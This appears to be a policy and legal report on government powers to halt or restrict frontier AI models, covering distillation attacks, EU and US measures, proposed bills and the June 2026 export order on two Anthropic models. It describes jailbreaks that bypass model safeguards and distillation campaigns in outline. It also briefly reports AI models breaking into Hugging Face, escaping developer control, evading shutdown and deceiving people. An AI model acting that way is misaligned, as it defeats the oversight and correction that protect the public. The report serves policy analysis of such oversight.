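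*DistillGuard* (2026) tested defences that change a model's output, such as rewording or shortening its answers, and found them generally insufficient to prevent distillation. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim of protection means little unless it specifies how many questions an attacker can ask, how much data the attacker has and how the attacker can interact with the model. They examined one defence and found that whether it counted as effective depended on these assumptions. Before accepting a developer's defence as proof of compliance, a regulator would need to know whether anyone had tested it against an attacker who could ask millions of questions.

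### Single answers, volume, or who is asking

A filter that checks each answer separately can stop instructions for making a nerve agent, but it will miss distillation, because each answer may be harmless on its own. *DistillGuard* points out that a developer cannot tell a single distillation request from a legitimate one.

Request volume is a better sign of copying when the copier carelessly sends too much through each account. Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts, which averaged roughly 43,000 exchanges each over three months. Moonshot was harder to spot. According to Infobae, it forwarded about 300,000 requests written by its own customers to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, about what an ordinary person might send.

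Checking who users are would help, but people copying a model use false identities and intermediaries. The most useful evidence may be signs that link accounts to one another. Anthropic connected the Alibaba accounts through a fixed instruction they all used to extract the model's reasoning (Exame, *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*, 2026). It would therefore make sense for assessors to look for groups of related accounts first, then measure each group's total volume, and examine the content only of groups that look suspicious.

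Even this requires storing and comparing the requests of millions of innocent customers. Exame reports that some of the forwarded exchanges contained sensitive information about individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments. Moonshot's customers thought they were talking to Kimi, and Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told them that their questions were going to an American company. They lost privacy when Moonshot forwarded their requests, and again when Anthropic investigated those requests.

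The agencies want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their findings, which would spread the data further. Companies could share only hashes of the requests, but a copier could avoid an exact match by changing one word of a request. Sharing payment details and account patterns would be harder to evade and would not have to reveal what customers wrote, but it would still let companies track people across services.

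### A regulator's own transcripts

Governments that test models also create sensitive data. If the AI Office sent 100,000 queries a day for 20 working days to the version of Heron without safeguards, it would hold two million questions with their answers. These might include attack instructions, and they could also be used to distill a copy of the model that lacks safeguards. *DistillGuard* describes attackers who replicate a model's capabilities with only a few thousand queries.

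Any foreign agency that received transcripts of a model's tests could gain part of the model's ability, even if the weights never left the developer's servers. If the tests drew on real customer logs, the transcripts might also contain personal information that data-protection law restricts. Allied testing institutes could exchange scores, methods and a few chosen examples, and invite foreign colleagues to read the rest on site. The testing agency should still keep the full record long enough to settle a dispute with the developer, since a score is hard to defend without the answers behind it.

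## Veto, suspension and direction: the powers compared

People use "veto" for almost any action a government takes against a model it has tested and found dangerous, but these powers work in different ways. One keeps a model off the market until officials approve its release, another withdraws it from customers who already depend on it, and several leave it on sale under new conditions. The EU already has most of these powers over models on its market. American officials have had to rely on export and procurement law or ask companies to act voluntarily, while Congress considers bills that would create new powers.

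### Seven powers

Prior approval makes a release illegal until the state consents. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from December 2026, would require it for advanced models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under a fixed delay, the developer waits for a set period while officials examine the model, and may then release it unless they have acted. The two powers differ most when officials do nothing, for example because they are overworked, since prior approval then blocks every model in the queue, while a fixed delay allows each to be released when its period ends.

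The American AI Security Act, a bill by Gottheimer and Lawler, would introduce prior approval with a time limit. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more, MeriTalk reports. Release would then generally depend on the agency's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Suspension temporarily withdraws a model that is already available, and recall withdraws it permanently. If the model runs only on the developer's machines, either order means switching off the service, and customers lose access within minutes. If the developer has published the weights, neither order removes the copies people have already downloaded.

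An order to add a safeguard changes the model but keeps it on sale. For example, officials might tell Heron's developer to block requests that name a hospital's network. This requires more knowledge than ordering a shutdown, because officials have to judge whether the filter would work. An order about who may be served bars some customers without changing the model. It can still have the effect of a suspension. The June export order concerned only foreign nationals, but two Anthropic models went offline as a result.

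A duty to keep a means of shutdown does not itself halt anything, but the other orders may be ineffective without it. A developer can halt a model on its own machines by blocking its traffic or cutting the power. It may be unable to halt an agent that has started programs on somebody else's computers, unless the developer planned for this beforehand.

The choice of power also decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. The earlier calculation for Heron put one criminal group's chance of disabling a hospital between 0.006% and 7.6% a year. Under prior approval, the developer would have to persuade officials with that evidence and would probably fail, so Heron would stay off the market. If officials needed a court order to suspend Heron, they would have to persuade a judge with the same evidence and would probably fail too, so Heron would stay on sale.

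| Power and example | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval (MONITOR Act, a bill) | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer has to satisfy the regulator | Release waits for the answer | The model normally stays off the market during an appeal |
| Fixed delay (American AI Security Act, a bill) | The NSA | Its own review, with the developer's test records | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | The developer may release if the review is late |
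| Suspension (EU interim measures) | The European Commission | An apparent breach of the AI Act and an urgent risk of serious damage | Before formal proceedings open | EU courts; the order normally stays in force meanwhile |
| Recall (Article 93 of the AI Act) | The European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed period | EU courts |
| Added safeguard (Article 93) | The European Commission | Serious concern arising from an evaluation of the model | After the evaluation | EU courts |
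| Limit on who may be served (US export letter) | BIS | Its own national-security judgement | On receipt of the letter | Export law excludes most ordinary court review |
| Means of shutdown (AI Kill Switch Act, a bill) | Congress sets the duty; Homeland Security orders its use | A threat of catastrophic harm | In place before an emergency | A challenge to the law itself |

### Why an EU "request" is an order

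Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a model's developer where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can ask the developer to comply with the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. It can ask for safeguards if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

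A request normally leaves the recipient free to refuse, but the Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 for not complying with an Article 93 request. It does not have to show that the developer broke any other rule. The request therefore changes the developer's legal position, which is the test the EU courts apply when they decide whether a company can challenge an official act. A developer could probably challenge the request in court without waiting for a fine.

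Under Article 93, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can ask for safeguards against systemic risk, but oddly the article sets no such condition for a recall, which is far more drastic. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would be unlikely to accept a recall on weaker evidence than a safeguard such as a filter requires. By early December the Commission had announced no evaluation of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so it could not yet demand safeguards from either company on this ground.

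The fine may also be too small to make a developer obey. Suppose a company with a turnover of €30 billion earns €3 billion a year from one model in Europe. Its maximum fine for ignoring a recall is 3% of turnover, or €900 million, which is less than four months of the model's European income. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can charge a platform a daily penalty for as long as it defies an order. Article 101 of the AI Act provides for a fine but no daily penalty, so the Commission would probably have to open a second case against a company that paid and still ignored the recall.

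Most disputes will probably end in a negotiated settlement. If a developer offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the European Commission can make the offer legally binding and take no further action. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks its promise, the measures do not work or the risk changes significantly. The developer benefits from this arrangement because it can propose a safeguard its engineers know how to build.

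### Interim measures under Article 5(3)

Requests, dialogue and evaluation take time. In emergencies, Article 5(3) of the same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also find prima facie that the developer has infringed the Act, meaning a breach appears likely on a first look at the evidence.

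The second condition limits the power more than it first seems to. Suppose Heron's developer followed the EU's Code of Practice, and researchers then found an unforeseen way past the safeguards. The danger would be urgent, but the developer might not have broken any rule. The Commission could reply that Article 55 obliges developers to reduce systemic risk, so an obviously dangerous model is a sign of a breach. If a court rejected that argument, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

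A developer facing an interim order would have fewer express rights than one facing a fine. In fining proceedings, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings and let it see the documents behind them. The regulation provides no equivalent for interim measures, sets no limit on how long they last, and allows access to the file only after preliminary findings. The developer would still have the general right to be heard under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It could also ask the EU's General Court to suspend the order, but it would have to show that waiting for a full judgment would do it serious and irreparable harm.

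The regulation leaves two larger questions open. The first is whether the Commission can still impose interim measures once it has opened a case. The text allows them "before opening proceedings", so on a literal reading it cannot. If the Commission opens the reported proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it may therefore lose its fastest tool against both companies while their cases run. The second question is whether the Commission could give itself this power. The regulation cites articles of the AI Act that authorise the Commission to settle detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining procedures, and none of its six recitals mentions interim measures. A developer could argue that keeping a product off the market is too important to count as a procedural detail, and that only the EU's legislators can grant such a power.

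The Commission's record in competition law suggests that it would use the power sparingly. It has a similar power against companies that abuse their market position, although in those cases the damage must be irreparable as well as serious. It used that power in 2019 for the first time in 18 years, when it ordered the chip company Broadcom to change its contracts.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has not yet given any agency the power to block a model because of the risk it poses. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto what they pass.

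Transformer identifies three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a summary of a new version on 19 November, which makes the federal rules a minimum, and that the full text had not appeared by 29 November. Transformer notes that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. The power to block would therefore matter a great deal, because officials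 could not simply cite a rule that a model breaks.

Under the July text of the bill, published by the US House of Representatives, a developer has done enough if the anticipated benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose Heron prevents €2 billion of cybercrime a year but carries a 2% annual chance of an attack that costs €20 billion. The expected loss is €400 million a year, a fifth of the benefit, so Heron passes. It would fail the 1% limit that its developer promised in the earlier example. A balancing test allows a very useful model to be quite dangerous, and it depends on benefit estimates that the developer is best placed to supply.

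Under the same text, government-licensed private evaluators would examine developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a proper remedy. This would give evaluators a reason to report problems even when a client would prefer silence, and would give the regulator evidence for an order.

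The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would require approval before release. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the developer and lets the regulator block a model before it has customers who would protest at losing it.

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published only an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. The act would provide "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Transformer, it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

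A limit on capability growth is a new kind of direction, since it applies to a company's research rather than to a finished model. Officials would need a measure of capability that everyone accepts, and METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show that such a measure is still far off. Permanent evaluators inside the company would at least see progress before release. Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, and developers could train and release several more models in that time.

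### Kill switches, waiting periods and California

The AI Kill Switch Act appeared in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes the bill as a response. It would require developers to build effective shutdown capabilities into the most advanced systems. After consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order a temporary slowdown or termination of a model that threatens catastrophic harm (Kyler, 2026, *Legislation to control AI is promising*). Kyler, who runs an environmental group in Georgia, doubts that such safeguards would work on systems that have shown they can deceive people.

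A slowdown would be useful against an agent doing damage at many sites at once, because it would give engineers time to work out which copies were causing the damage without cutting off every customer. The bill also puts a different department in charge than Transformer's three proposals do. If Congress passed it alongside any of them, Homeland Security and Commerce could reach different conclusions about the same model.

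Senator John Kennedy planned a separate Senate kill-switch bill in September, when senators saw no timetable for a vote on any AI bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would combine a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies, and would override state AI laws.

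A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safeguards in place. Officials would not have to weigh evidence about particular models, but deciding which models fall under the ban could be just as hard.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of waiting period. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to build more advanced ones. This fixed delay applies to internal use, so it would cover models that the company never sells. It would be difficult to enforce from outside, because only the company can see which model is writing its code. Amodei also wants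 independent evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, which would make enforcement easier.

California may act before Congress does. Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations on 18 November that would require companies to prepare independently verified ways to shut down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026). California could also cap the computing power a company uses for AI systems that do AI research, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. A cap on computing power is easier to define than a limit on capabilities, though inspectors would still have to distinguish the chips used for this research from the others. None of this is law, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

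### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. The bill had no sponsor, but it set out in unusual detail how the power to stop a model could rest with a judge.

The process would start with an outside evaluator, which would have to be registered with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If the evaluator found an imminent risk of the listed kind, it would have 72 hours to tell the department. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model's development, release or internal use. No agency, including Commerce, could suspend the model on its own authority, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

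The judge could act only on an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. On the earlier invented figures, an attack using Heron would cost at most €500 million, so even a certain attack would not meet the financial test. Commerce would have to show that more than 50 patients might die or suffer serious injury. It might well be able to show this for a large hospital, but it would need medical evidence that a laboratory test of the model does not provide.

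Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. The draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said Commerce would have to show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. He also thought the draft would stop state courts from suspending a model to protect the public, a power they have now. If he is right, some models would be harder to stop than they are today.

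thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects reactions from several specialists. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in its emergency power and in how much the regulator could decide. He saw a case for both choices if one does not trust the executive branch to use such powers responsibly. He was harder on the evaluators, who would not need a licence, because developers could then shop for the least demanding one.

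Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and that courts can act quickly in an emergency, as they do over dangerous workplaces. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, used the same comparison against him. Under US workplace-safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, so the danger stops before the case is argued. Mowshowitz would want the same for models, followed by a quick challenge in court.

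A short amendment allowing a temporary order of a few days could settle that disagreement and leave the judge in charge. Other agencies' powers are a harder question. Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls or the government's other national-security powers, but the draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model. An export letter forbidding a developer to serve certain users would not literally be a suspension, even if the developer had to switch the model off to comply. A court would have to decide whether the bill's ban covered orders that have the effect of a suspension without being one, and Anthropic has more reason than most companies to want a clear answer.

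According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism. Cimino promised clearer language on the role of the states, including their power to regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Amodei's outline of 30 November again included a government power to block unsafe models.

### Direction without an order

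In June 2026 OpenAI released a model in stages at the government's request. No statute required this, and OpenAI was free to refuse. Such a request can limit who uses a model, just as a formal order might, but it produces no decision that a court could review and often no public record of the government's reasons.

Executive Order 14409 makes this kind of influence more regular, because the government helps to choose the "trusted partners" that get a covered model early. A bank that the government leaves out has to wait to test its own systems. It cannot easily check why it was left out, because the White House has not published the framework. The developer also has a reason to accept the government's list, because it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

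The government has also used its own purchases to put pressure on a developer. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Such a designation governs what the government buys and does not take a model off the market, but companies that sell to the Pentagon also have to worry about using a supplier with that label. Anthropic was already fighting the designation in court when it published its policy framework in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

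In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Both rulings can stand because the government made the two designations under different laws, but one valid designation is enough to keep Anthropic under pressure. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling was still in force in mid-November.

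The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A commander does not want a supplier to be able to alter or disable software during an operation. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep that ability. Congress could exempt military copies, but those would then be the hardest to stop if the model itself misbehaved.

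### Powers over the buildings

Governments have long had powers to block building projects or issue directions about them, and some of these powers already apply to data centres. Most work through controls on ownership, security or supplies, and none requires a finding about an AI model.

The United States can undo a foreign purchase through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews deals for threats to national security. In June 2022 MineOne, a company with majority Chinese ownership, bought land within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, which houses nuclear missiles. It installed computers there to mine cryptocurrency. MineOne had not told CFIUS, which learned of the purchase from a member of the public. On 13 May 2024 President Biden ordered the company to remove its equipment within 90 days and sell the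 land within 120.

The President needed credible evidence that the foreign owner might act in a way that threatened national security, and a finding that other laws were inadequate. He did not have to show that MineOne had spied or done anything else wrong. Courts cannot review the President's judgement, but after a similar order against a Chinese-owned wind-farm company, a US appeals court ruled in 2014 that the owner must at least see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it.

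The same steps would work against a foreign-owned AI data centre, and faster than any AI law, but they depend on a foreign buyer, so CFIUS has no authority over Amazon's site in Indiana. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 also lets ministers block purchases by British buyers or attach conditions to them. Its sensitive sectors include data infrastructure and AI, but it too applies only when control changes, so a company that builds a new data centre and keeps it may never trigger a review.

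Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which covers data storage and processing, lets a minister order an operator to do something or stop doing it if there is a risk to security, even when there has been no sale. The minister must first have an adverse assessment from the domestic intelligence agency, have tried to negotiate in good faith, and be satisfied that no other regulation would deal with the risk. These conditions suit a case where a hostile state has influence over an operator. They would fit much less well if a well-run company were training a dangerous model, since the risk would come from the work and not from who controls the site.

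The United States can also influence facilities abroad by controlling chip exports. Under the November export rule, BIS can refuse a licence for a foreign data centre with large Chinese customers, or attach conditions such as checks on remote users. An operator that ignores the conditions risks losing its supply of American chips. BIS has no comparable leverage over a site that runs on Huawei chips, or one that already has all the American chips it needs.

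Local authorities may stop more data centres than any national security agency. In the November 2026 elections, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Their objections are largely about electricity, water and cost. A planning refusal can block a frontier training site as effectively as a safety regulator could, but it can just as easily block a hospital's data centre.

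An order to close a site also leaves the model intact. A developer could copy the weights out in minutes and run them on rented machines elsewhere the same day. If the order interrupted a training run, the developer would lose only the work done since it last saved a copy. To stop the model, the state would need a second order, addressed to the company, that covers the weights.

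## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models three days after their release. Congress wrote that law for goods and technical information that leave the country, but the department applied it to a service people used over the internet. The models were offline for two to three weeks.

### From release to shutdown

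Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers that blocked most requests related to hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

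At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included both a customer in Paris and a Canadian engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

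Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, uses such letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

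Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer that night. Its other models stayed available. Many companies had built the models into their own software through the API, so checking passports at login would not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig warned these companies that a foreign employee might reach a controlled model indirectly, through a sales platform or a coding tool.

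### Two accounts of the danger

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the export order was a last resort after Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He also said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he did not explain why these two models posed it.

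Anthropic replied the same night that the bypass had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. By 30 June it had tested this and found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, a Chinese company's model already had the ability that the order was meant to keep from Chinese military intelligence.

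Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic is an interested party, and neither Amazon's report nor the government's evaluation is public.

The comparison with weaker models also covers only what the bypass had been shown to do. An official could reasonably worry that someone would extend the bypass to the abilities that set Fable 5 apart. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, no company could release a frontier model.

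### The partial exemption and the terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Under it, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

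The version with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who used the model, since they could vet a hundred organisations but not the whole public.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and Anthropic passes these to Opus 4.8.

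Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and assign staff to help them test both.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
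- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others can find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic and the Commerce Department had no such scale on 12 June, which is partly why they disagreed so completely about the same report.

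Anthropic described the commitments as an extension of almost two years of cooperation. Ten days before the letter, Executive Order 14409 had let each company choose whether to give early access, but Anthropic made its promise while the government could still keep the company's best product off the market.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows the commerce secretary to impose "interim controls", for example by informing a person that an export needs a licence. Congress therefore did foresee letters of this kind. But the power covers only technology that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. In that process, several departments, including Defense, Energy and State, must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would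 work, and must invite public comment.

The two models were three days old, so the agencies cannot have identified them specifically beforehand. The government would have to show that the agencies had already identified a broader category that includes them.

The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence by letter for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or two groups of heavily restricted countries. Lutnick used it to cover every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion some factual basis, but calls the worldwide reach unprecedented.

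The government could point out that the regulation requires a risk that the item will reach one of those services, wherever the customer is. Someone in Brazil, for example, could pass a login to Russian military intelligence. But the same risk exists for almost anything sold abroad, so this reading would leave the word "specific" with very little meaning.

Section 744.22 also made a licence hard to get, because BIS reviews applications under it with a presumption of denial. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply, but BIS would probably have refused a French bank's application. Negotiation was a more realistic way to regain access, and the June exemption removed the licence requirement rather than granting licences.

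### The missing review

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter.

That is a good defence of the letter under section 744.22(b), which mentions no other agency, but a poor one under section 4817, where the interim power depends on an interagency process. Kessler also denied that the order was "based on a phone call", after a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks, and when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. It is unclear what CAISI had concluded before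 12 June.

Two Democrats and two Republicans had already asked Lutnick for the evidence in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Their twelve questions included whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

At the hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers who ignore the voluntary route in Order 14409 now know this. A developer would now have to weigh the risk of a similar letter before declining to take part.

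### Whether using a model is an export

Both provisions apply only if somebody exports something. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, the model's answers, and any access to the running model.

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.

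The regulations also define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some of the models' answers might qualify, such as those that help build controlled hacking tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the order targeted the models and did not mention particular kinds of answer. Most of the answers it blocked did not exist yet, and BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release of it. A ban on all foreign users would then have to be justified as a precaution against weak safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were weak.

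BIS had already given its opinion on access three times. In 2009 it advised that rented computing capacity falls outside the regulations, as quoted by BSA (2023), a software industry group. In 2011 it decided that a foreigner who maintains a cloud company's servers does not thereby receive an export of the customers' data, though Learn Export Compliance notes that access to other controlled technology could still need a licence. The third opinion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014) concerned software that customers use in full on a remote server without downloading it, which closely resembles the use of Fable 5. The 2011 qualification about other controlled technology could support applying the order to Anthropic's own engineers, who may handle the weights, but it does not support applying it to ordinary customers.

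The government's best reply is that a foreign user can obtain part of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original program from object code, yet giving it to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export. The comparison has little bearing on users abroad. A simpler objection is that distillation takes a huge number of requests, whereas the order stopped foreigners from making even one.

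Congress was also considering whether to give BIS this power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (The Lobby News, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would let the department control remote access to an item whose use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie). The Senate version's sponsors said the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Sen. Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, press release, 2025). Critics of the June order infer that BIS did not have the power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. BIS's own three opinions are stronger evidence that it lacked the power.

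### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). The American company, which has employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

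Legion had few ways to challenge the order because the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the general law that lets people sue an agency for acting arbitrarily or without public notice. Legion therefore argued that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. Harvard Law Review treats that protection as a feature of sanctions law that the export regulations lack. But section 4817(b)(4) forbids the secretary to use that section to control anything the sanctions statute protects. If a court agreed with Legion, Lutnick's section 4817 ground would probably fail, but his other ground, section 744.22(b), would remain.

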